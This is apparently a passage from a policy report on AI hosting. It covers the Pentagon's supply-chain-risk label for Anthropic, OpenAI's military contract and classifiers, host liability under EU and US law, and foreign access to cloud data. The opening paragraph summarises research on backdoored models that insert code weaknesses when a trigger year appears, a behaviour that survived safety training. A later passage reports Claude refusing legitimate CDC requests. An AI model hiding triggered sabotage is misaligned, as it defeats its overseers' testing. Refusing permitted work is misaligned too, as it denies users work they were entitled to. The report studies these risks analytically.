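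Deliberate tampering would be even harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained experimental models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and testers who did not think of changing the year could have missed it. But any developer could tamper with a model in this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. The danger is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly. Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

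Anthropic's challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. They said the Pentagon applied the label because Anthropic refused its terms, according to the text reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they also weighed a financial loss to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the label on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second challenge, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

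On 25 September the judges voted two to one to uphold the label. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

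Anthropic could not cause such a shutdown remotely, but a model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on a closed network where the developer sees nothing. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a military model did the same during an operation, there might be nobody who could fix it in time. Katsas's worry is therefore reasonable when applied to training, though the Pentagon might find such refusals when testing the model.

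The judges disagreed mainly about what the law means by a supply-chain risk. The law covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave these words neutral meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, whether Anthropic is a risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that under the majority's reading any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

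CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in the narrower reading, but its concern is serious. Software licences nearly always restrict use, and under the majority's interpretation an openly stated restriction may count against a supplier much as a hidden defect would.

The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws, and only the law in the San Francisco case refers to an adversary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's earlier injunction, from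 March, but both sides asked the appeals court in that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permit "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the agreement also bars the Pentagon from using the company's models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens' behaviour.

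OpenAI uses technical safeguards and security-cleared staff, as well as its contract, to enforce limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon gets no copy to install on a drone or a laptop. OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and says these let it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the limits. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI may end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

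The contract's published wording is narrower than the summary of the limits. Its clause on autonomous weapons forbids the models to direct them independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

OpenAI says the limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The contract does cite the directive by date, 25 January 2023. But its clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause means whatever policy applies at the time.

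On 2 March the two sides added a clause that forbids the Pentagon to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covers personal data that the government buys from commercial sources, which closes an important gap, because an agency can buy location records that it might otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Amodei had warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, and the clause would probably not cover that because it applies only to intentional surveillance.

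OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to work after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon that stays in contact with a data centre, or for a cloud model that chooses a target and sends the coordinates to a separate weapon. In those cases OpenAI would depend on its classifiers and the contract to prevent this use.

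On OpenAI's account, the Pentagon gave it far more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see any prompts, while OpenAI can run and update classifiers on the Pentagon's requests. If Hegseth's main concern had been that a supplier might interfere with a model in use, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried him more. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so its safeguards enforce limits that the Pentagon agreed to. That distinction is fair, but it bears on whether the Pentagon trusts OpenAI's intentions and does not reduce OpenAI's ability to interfere.

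Amodei reportedly dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. He was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company lost, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what happens after a classifier flags a military request, including whether the software blocks it, who reviews it, and whether a commander can overrule the result. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

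### What outsiders can check

| | Right to limit use | Ways to notice a breach | Ways to stop one | What the public can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Israeli defence ministry | Yes, under its standard terms | Business records and outside tips | Can disable services | The terms and Microsoft's statements |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus | Reportedly no right to suspend | Unclear | Can switch off machines, but may break the contract | Press reports of leaked documents |
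| Anthropic, Claude Gov | Two contractual limits, now in dispute | None of its own | None after deployment, apart from refusals it has trained into the model | Court records |
| OpenAI, Pentagon | Limits tied largely to existing law | Classifiers and cleared staff, by its own account | Its safeguards, or ending the contract | Excerpts that OpenAI published |

Anthropic's lack of access is the best-established fact in the table, because the government had strong reason to challenge it in court and did not. OpenAI's claims have not been tested in a comparable way. Readers can compare OpenAI's contract excerpts with its summary of them, but cannot tell whether the classifiers detect surveillance or whether anyone has switched them off.

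Cleared staff only partly solve the problem. They may see what outsiders cannot, but they work for a company that profits from the contract, and secrecy law may prevent them from telling the public about a breach. The Pentagon also planned a working group with AI developers and cloud companies, which could help them agree on standards but would consist of the buyer and its suppliers.

Congressional committees and inspectors general, the officials who investigate government agencies from within, can obtain classified evidence and don't sell AI, so they would be better placed to check that the safeguards work, provided they receive the information. The law in the San Francisco case requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures it considered before excluding a supplier. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had sent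 six identical notices without discussing such measures.

### A safeguard or a private veto?

The argument for letting vendors limit military use has four premises:

1. Some military and intelligence uses of AI are unlawful, or do serious harm that the law does not yet forbid.
2. Secrecy often prevents courts and legislators from finding out in time.
3. A vendor can notice or prevent some of these uses.
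4. The vendor's mistakes would do less harm than the uses it prevents.

Some harmful uses remain lawful. A model can combine thousands of purchased records into a detailed account of someone's life, even though each purchase may be legal. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use the models for it. If that is true, Anthropic's surveillance limit would have blocked little that the Pentagon planned to do, although the Pentagon could still object to a supplier having any say in the matter.

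Anthropic wanted more than a safeguard against unlawful use, which "all lawful uses" already excludes, at least on paper. The dispute was over uses that the government might consider lawful but Anthropic considered dangerous, and over who would decide in doubtful cases.

Secrecy is an obstacle to oversight. In the Israeli case, the public learned of the recordings from people who talked to reporters. But government overseers can read classified files, while Anthropic could not read even the risk scores. The premise that vendors can notice or prevent misuse is the weakest of the four, because Microsoft needed a newspaper's help and Anthropic had only its customer's promise. OpenAI's arrangement could provide what both companies lacked, if it works as described.

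How the harms compare depends on the kind of limit. When Amodei says that Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, he is describing his own product, which he knows better than most generals do. Setting that limit is like rating a lorry's axle for ten tonnes, and does not amount to trying to run the army. A company has no special knowledge of which wars or surveillance programmes are just, so its views on them deserve less deference. A model that refused a lawful request during a rescue could also lead to deaths.

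The opposing argument starts from democratic authority:

1. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces act within the law.
2. A vendor that forbids lawful uses takes over part of that decision.
3. The government cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere.
4. It may therefore insist on all lawful uses and exclude vendors that refuse.

In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Whether a supplier's limit on use takes over part of such a decision depends on when the limit applies. If the Pentagon knows about the limit before it signs, it can plan around it or buy something else. If the supplier must approve exceptions by phone during an operation, it has something much closer to a veto.

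Thayer (2026), writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of an AI supplier on which its missions depend. This argument is stronger once the military has built its systems around one model, because replacing it takes months (the Pentagon allowed itself six).

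Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government has nowhere else to go. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in May. If the model does not meet the government's needs, the government can decline to buy it. This argument would not hold if every leading developer imposed the same limits. OpenAI says several other developers generally share its three limits, so a few companies might one day decide a question of military policy among themselves, which would be a better example of a private veto than anything Anthropic did alone.

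Even if all the other premises are true, they justify refusing to buy from a vendor more clearly than they justify calling it a security risk. Refusing to buy gives the Pentagon control over its own operations. The security-risk label also harms the vendor's reputation and its other business, which discourages other companies from refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic made this argument when it asked for a rehearing, saying that US companies could face punishment for such refusals, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

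If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it may also discourage developers from disclosing their models' limits. Suppose two developers each train a model that refuses to select human targets. One writes the limit into its contract, and the other agrees to "all lawful uses" without mentioning it. The developer that disclosed the limit would have more reason to fear the label, although the Pentagon would be much safer knowing about the refusal before an operation began.

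## Whether monitoring raises or lowers a host's liability

Monitoring produces evidence of what a host knew about its customers, and an injured person can use that evidence in court. A host that checks content may learn of a particular crime or danger, and the law may then hold it responsible for failing to act. Not checking avoids that knowledge, but a court may decide that a careful company would have looked.

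The seriousness of each risk depends on the law behind the claim. Under the EU's hosting rules, liability depends mainly on what the host knew, while under negligence law it depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Product liability depends on whether the product was unsafe, so a manufacturer can be liable for a danger it never noticed.

### The EU's exemption for hosts

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects companies that carry or store other people's information, and it lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. A host is not liable for illegal material a customer stores if the host doesn't know about it, or quickly removes or blocks it after finding out. When someone claims damages, the host can also lose this protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. A host that loses the protection is liable only if some other law makes it responsible.

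Suppose the fraud gang from the earlier example stores its scripts for deceiving pensioners on a host's disks. The host is exempt from liability while it doesn't know about the scripts, even if it knows in general that criminals use its service. If a victim reports the scripts and says exactly where they are, the host has knowledge of them, provided that a diligent company could recognise the fraud without a detailed legal examination.

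A host can also gain knowledge from its own investigations. If an employee finds the scripts while checking for abuse, the host loses its exemption for them if it leaves them online. If the host suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must also promptly inform the authorities.

Under the Act, a host does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. According to the Act's explanatory text, such checks should be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the software should be reliable enough to keep errors low. A host that kept suspending toxicology wards' accounts because of an inaccurate classifier might therefore struggle to show diligence.

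The Act also greatly reduces a host's liability risk from not monitoring. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still order a host to stop a particular infringement, but they could hardly remove its liability exemption because it had not scanned every customer.

It is less clear whether a host "knows" something when its software raises a flag that nobody reads. In the earlier example, most of the accounts the classifier flagged were innocent, so a flag alone would not make a crime obvious. An alert that quoted one of the gang's scripts and explained the fraud would come much closer to doing so. A court would probably have little sympathy for a host that deliberately left such alerts unread.

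A host also has legal duties when it acts on a suspicion. If it suspends a customer for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must normally give reasons and say whether it relied on automated detection. It must also take the customer's rights into account when it applies its terms. Suspending every flagged account therefore does not remove the host's legal risk.

### Whether a model platform is a host

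The exemption covers information that customers provide. On a managed model platform, the host's machines generate the answers, so the exemption is harder to apply.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the customised versions of the chatbot they build. They want the EU to impose its heaviest duties on ChatGPT, so they are not trying to win OpenAI an exemption. Much of their comparison depends on how search engines are classified, and they acknowledge that scholars haven't agreed on this.

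If this argument is right and storing prompts is what makes a service a host, a platform that promises zero data retention has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that keeps prompts for 30 days. It could instead claim to be a "mere conduit", the Act's category for services that only transmit information, but a conduit must not modify that information, and a model that turns a blood result into a prescription does far more than transmit it.

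Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the main categories in the Digital Services Act (DSA). An April 2026 Verfassungsblog analysis found that generative AI resembles services the EU already regulates but is hard to place among them.

The European Commission partly avoided the problem on 31 August, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that labelling it an online platform instead would have implied that a model's output is other people's content, and so given OpenAI a liability shield. But if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines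 are hosts too, the question of whether the output is other people's content arises under either label.

The decision also doesn't settle the position of Bedrock or Foundry, which sell models to businesses. The most sensible approach is to separate the customer's material from the model's. The exemption can apply to a patient's chart that the hospital uploads, because the hospital supplied that information. The Act withholds the exemption from information that the provider supplies, and a dose that the provider's model chose looks much more like information of that kind. A host could reply that the hospital's prompt caused the answer. That argument would be convincing if the hospital had asked the model to translate an existing prescription, but less so if it had asked what to prescribe.

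The exemption also concerns illegal content, and a mistaken dose isn't usually illegal the way a fraud script is. The injured kidney patient would be more likely to rely on product liability or negligence.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers software, including AI that customers use through the cloud. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

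ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive makes a company selling an AI agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for purely financial losses. A tenant who missed a rent payment because a bank's agent wrongly froze their account would need a different legal claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Proving that it did not itself know of the defect is not enough, so a developer that never checked whether its model gave wrong doses for kidney patients could not use that ignorance as a defence.

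The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, and the directive covers publicly funded products too. A hospital that builds a dosing agent is therefore probably the agent's manufacturer, while the company that trained the model makes a component. If a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from either the hospital or the company.

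A host's legal role depends on what it supplies. Amazon would be the manufacturer of a model sold under its own name. If it supplied a US developer's model to European customers, it might count as the importer, which is also liable, or as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

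Renting out a machine is a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. It does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if that service is within the manufacturer's control. Rented processors might qualify, but internet access does not. The patient would still have to show that the service was defective, for example because a faulty server had altered the blood result.

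Monitoring matters under these rules because manufacturers remain responsible for software they can still update. If flags reveal a dosing error, the developer can correct it before it injures anyone else. The flags may also become evidence, because once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant records and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

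Deleting all records would not necessarily help a host or developer. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely. A court can also presume that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but may struggle to without records.

### Which products and countries the new rules cover

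As corrected, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was on sale before then, so a claim about that model would normally fall under the previous 1985 rules, which do not mention software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

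A hospital that first uses its own agent in January 2027 puts a new product into service, even if the agent contains an older model. If that model outputs the wrong dose, the hospital could face stricter liability than the model's developer. A court would have to decide how the dates apply to an agent and the model inside it.

Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 others had draft laws. On 1 December, Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), on the German technology site ifun.de, reported that the new law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

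A patient normally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, judges would have to interpret existing law as consistently with the directive as they could. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for when a patient's difficulty in proving a case triggers a presumption.

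Claims that a host was careless still depend mainly on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, partly to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability legislation, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

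### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Two US court decisions in the 1990s showed that monitoring could increase an online service's liability. In 1991 a federal court in New York refused to hold CompuServe liable for a defamatory post it knew nothing about. CompuServe did not review its forums, and the court treated it much like a bookshop. Four years later, a New York state court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because it tried to remove offensive posts from its boards.

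Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, an online service is not liable as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it may in good faith remove material it considers objectionable. Courts have generally held that a service keeps this immunity after it learns about the material. A US host that found a customer's defamatory web page and left it online could therefore still be immune, while an EU host that did the same could lose its exemption.

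*Platform responsibility in the European Union* describes the US immunity as absolute, except for federal crimes and certain claims about intellectual property and sex trafficking. That is a little too broad for AI, because Section 230 protects a service from claims about other people's information, and it defines the source of information as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing it.

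A company that runs a model seems to be at least partly responsible for creating its answers. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230 immunity, although the court did not decide the point. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges its training data in response to a user's prompt. That argument is stronger for a model that quotes a web page than for one that chooses an antibiotic dose for a particular patient.

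A company that rents out machines has a much stronger claim to immunity. If the hospital installs its own model, the host does not help write the prescription. On a managed platform, the host may have contributed along with the developer, for example by changing the model's instructions or rewriting its output.

### What US privacy law lets a host read and disclose

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts disclosure more than it restricts a provider's own reading. It generally forbids outsiders to intercept messages in transit, but allows interception if a participant consents or if a provider must do it to run the service or protect its property. A provider may also access what its own service stores. Federal law therefore leaves considerable room for abuse monitoring, especially if the hospital has agreed to it.

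State laws can be stricter. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. If a patient talks directly to the hospital's agent, the hospital's agreement with AWS may not show that the patient consented to monitoring.

A service offered to the public usually cannot disclose the contents of communications to outsiders without permission. It can return them to the customer that sent them, and it may inform the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. A host that noticed a dangerous dose could therefore warn its hospital customer, and could hardly cite privacy law as a reason for not doing so.

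Courts haven't settled how this law applies to AI platforms. Part of its ban on disclosure applies to storage or processing providers only if they have no authority to access content for other purposes. A contract that lets a host read prompts for its own purposes could therefore weaken the customer's legal protection. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. A host could answer that abuse monitoring is part of providing the service.

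### When a careful host would have looked

A patient who sues a host for negligence in the US must show that the host owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury. Duty is usually the hardest of these to prove, because companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from other people's actions.

A company can take on a legal duty by promising protection. Suppose a host tells a hospital that it will check every antibiotic order for kidney problems, and the hospital stops making its own checks. If the host checks carelessly and a patient is harmed, the patient could argue that the hospital relied on the host. Scanning the hospital's prompts for terrorism would not amount to a promise to check its antibiotic orders.

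The strongest precedent against companies that choose not to monitor is probably a 1932 US appeals court decision. The court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A patient could make the same argument against a host that failed to use a cheap and reliable dose checker.

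Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the hospital's agent sends 525,000 orders a year, one in 100,000 seriously injures a patient, and each injury costs $200,000. The expected loss is:

525,000 × 1/100,000 × $200,000 ≈ $1 million a year

A checker that prevented half the injuries would save about $500,000. If it cost $20,000, leaving it out would look careless, but the calculation does not show who should have installed it. A court would have more reason to blame the hospital than the host, because the hospital knows its patients and can set its own dose limits.

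In recent lawsuits, plaintiffs have used a provider's monitoring against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that it neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. Their claim therefore rests partly on the danger they say OpenAI's software had already found, and not only on what OpenAI should have discovered. OpenAI denies responsibility.

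Victims' families sued OpenAI after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier and considered telling the police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. A company that had never monitored the account would not have had to defend that decision, but it also could not have warned anyone.

Google's position in a Florida case was closer to a host's, because it had supplied computing and technology to the chatbot company Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against Google over a teenager's death to proceed. The complaint alleged that Google knew the chatbot was dangerous. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether that was true. Google did have much closer ties to the company than an ordinary host would, since Character's founders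 had developed similar technology while working at Google.

### One wrong dose and three hosts

Suppose the hospital's agent orders a full dose of an antibiotic for the kidney patient in the earlier example, and the patient is badly injured. In each version of this case, the dose and injury are the same, but the host acts differently.

In the first version, the host only rents out machines, and the hospital runs an open-weight model on them. In the second, the host runs the model and filters its output for threats and sexual material, but nothing checks doses. In the third, the host runs the model and stores the prompts. Two weeks before the injury, the host's checker flagged nine similar dosing errors at the hospital, but nobody opened the alert or told the hospital.

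The table assumes that the new EU rules apply to both the agent and the model. "Maker" includes a company that sells a model under its own name.

| | Rents machines | Filters for threats and sexual material | Stored and ignored a dosing flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host knew | Nothing about the dose | Nothing about the dosing error | Its records identified the error and the hospital |
| EU product liability | Unlikely unless the machine was faulty | Possible if it is the model's maker or importer | The same, and the flag helps prove a defect |
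| National negligence law in the EU | Weak claim | Weak claim unless it promised dose checks | Much stronger, if it owed the patient a duty |
| US negligence law | Very weak claim, with a good argument for immunity | Weak claim unless it promised dose checks | Strongest of the three, though duty remains disputed |

The first host has the lowest risk of liability, but the patient may have fewer companies to sue. The EU directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the model met that description, its developer would be exempt, and the hospital that built it into an agent could be liable for the model's defect.

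The second host's filter does little to change the result, because nobody would expect it to recognise a dosing mistake. That would change if the host sold the filter as a medication-safety tool. Under the EU directive, a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, can be defective if it fails to do so. A dose checker that let the order through could therefore be defective even if the rest of the platform worked properly.

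The third host is in the worst position because it could probably have prevented the injury by sending an email. The result would be different if the alert had arrived ten minutes before the patient took the drug, since even a prompt warning might have come too late. It would also matter if the alert had given only a category and a count. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the host could reasonably have understood the danger and acted in time.

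Suppose the third host had instead phoned the hospital on the day of the flag, and the hospital had left the agent running. The host would have good evidence that it had taken care, and the hospital would be much more at fault. If the host also made the model, however, its product liability in the EU would remain. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient when someone else contributed to the injury, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

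Monitoring most clearly increases a host's liability when the host discovers a specific danger and does nothing. When the host can act on the warning, monitoring may prevent both the injury and the lawsuit. A small host with nobody to read alerts has a reason not to collect them, even if its customers would be safer with a better-staffed system.

### Proposed remedies

Lawmakers could protect hosts that monitor in good faith by providing that a voluntary check does not, by itself, create a new duty or remove an existing exemption from liability. The EU already does this for illegal content, and lawmakers could extend the same rule to negligence claims about AI. Hosts would then avoid the added liability that Prodigy faced for moderating its boards.

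The objection to a broad protection is that it could cover a host that finds dosing errors and ignores them. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof criticises the apparent widening of the EU liability exemption for hosts with sophisticated moderation, even though these hosts now play an important role in public debate. The protection would be easier to defend if it covered the decision to monitor and honest mistakes in monitoring, but not a failure to act on a clear warning.

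Another approach would require a host to act only when it has specific knowledge, for example from a detailed complaint or an alert that identifies a particular danger. The host would not have to investigate every customer or keep a hospital under constant surveillance to protect itself from lawsuits.

If hosts are liable only for what they know, a host could avoid responsibility by learning as little as possible. Complaints inform hosts fairly well about public web pages, which anyone can read and report, but poorly about a hospital's private prompts, because the patient may never discover that an AI agent chose the dose. A rule could treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but courts would have to distinguish a host that turned off its alerts to escape liability from one that turned them off because the hospital wanted confidentiality.

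Contracts can also shift the cost through an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. A hospital might indemnify a host for claims arising from the hospital's use of an agent, while a developer might indemnify the hospital for defects in the model. Companies can agree on these terms without a new law, and insurers can price the risk.

A customer's indemnity does little to protect the host if the customer cannot pay, and a small clinic could go bankrupt after one serious injury. The indemnity also doesn't affect the patient's rights, because the EU directive forbids contracts that limit a company's liability to an injured person. If a hospital promises to cover every claim, the host has less financial reason to open the dosing alerts it receives, even when no other company has received them.

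## Foreign hosts, national law and the power to cut off service

A government that asks for a "sovereign" cloud may want its data kept on its own territory, only its own courts to decide who can demand the data, or assurance that nobody abroad can switch the service off. A host can meet the first requirement by building a data centre there, but the other two depend on who owns and runs the host.

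Territory matters because police and inspectors can enter a building in their own country. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, of six leading US and Chinese hosts in October 2023. They found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had AI processors for rent. The EU had 11 of the 101 regions with such processors, and the Netherlands was the only country outside the US with Nvidia's best chip of the time. All 11 EU regions belonged to foreign companies, so their location gave European governments only part of the control they might want. These figures are three years old.

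Suppose a hospital in Dublin runs its prescribing agent on Bedrock and keeps everything in AWS's Irish region. Irish inspectors can visit the servers, but storing the records in Ireland doesn't prevent a US court from ordering Amazon to hand over data it controls there, or the US government from ordering an American company to stop serving foreigners.

### How a US warrant reaches a server in Ireland

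In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators a drug suspect's data from a server in Ireland. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A provider under US jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them.

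An American investigator who wants the Dublin hospital's prompts must swear that there is probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a specific crime. A judge has to approve the warrant, which must describe what the investigator may take. The investigator then serves it on Amazon in the US, and Amazon retrieves the prompts from Ireland. No Irish judge has to see the request. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a customer's name and connection times.

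According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the Act only restored an old rule and does not permit bulk collection. The department was defending its own powers, but it is right that France, Ireland, Spain and many other countries claim similar ones. Since August 2026 an EU regulation has also let authorities in one member state order a cloud company to produce electronic evidence, wherever the company stores it.

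It is not always clear which companies and data the Act covers. A European host that does enough business in the US may fall under US jurisdiction, and courts decide that case by case. Congress never defined "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. So if only the staff of a German subsidiary can open a file, lawyers can argue either way about whether the American parent controls the file.

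On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data in EU data centres would be kept from US authorities, PPC Land reported. The question concerned data from the body that buys for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Eleven months later the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry, also under oath, that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. The two statements can both be true. A town hall might reasonably rely on Microsoft's record, but a defence ministry has to plan for the possibility that US authorities will use their power to demand data. It also has to consider the surveillance powers that US intelligence agencies hold separately from the CLOUD Act.

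### How European law responds

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers foreign governments' access to non-personal data in the cloud, such as a utility's plans of its power grid. Hosts must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is normally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country gathers evidence for another.

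Without an agreement, the host may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons, and lets a court review the host's objections. The host must hand over only the minimum. It must also warn the customer beforehand, unless secrecy is necessary for a criminal investigation. The GDPR has a similar rule for personal data such as patients' charts, with more exceptions.

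These rules give an American host a good reason to contest an order, but they cannot cancel it. US courts weigh both countries' interests when the laws conflict. A host that loses must break one country's law or the other's, and the hospital or utility has no say in that choice.

The Data Act also makes it easier to leave a host. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The host must then keep the service running through a transition of normally 30 days, or up to seven months if the move is technically difficult. From 12 January 2027, hosts may not charge for switching. These rules, like the exit plans that DORA requires of banks, help customers that have time to prepare. They would not have helped with the US order of June 2026, which took effect the same evening.

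France has gone further for its most sensitive data by setting conditions on who owns the host. Its cybersecurity agency, Anssi, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to hosts that are protected against non-European law. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the same National Assembly inquiry that his company could never qualify, because it is an American company with American capital. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records his testimony and de Bilbao's.

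### The monitoring log as something to demand

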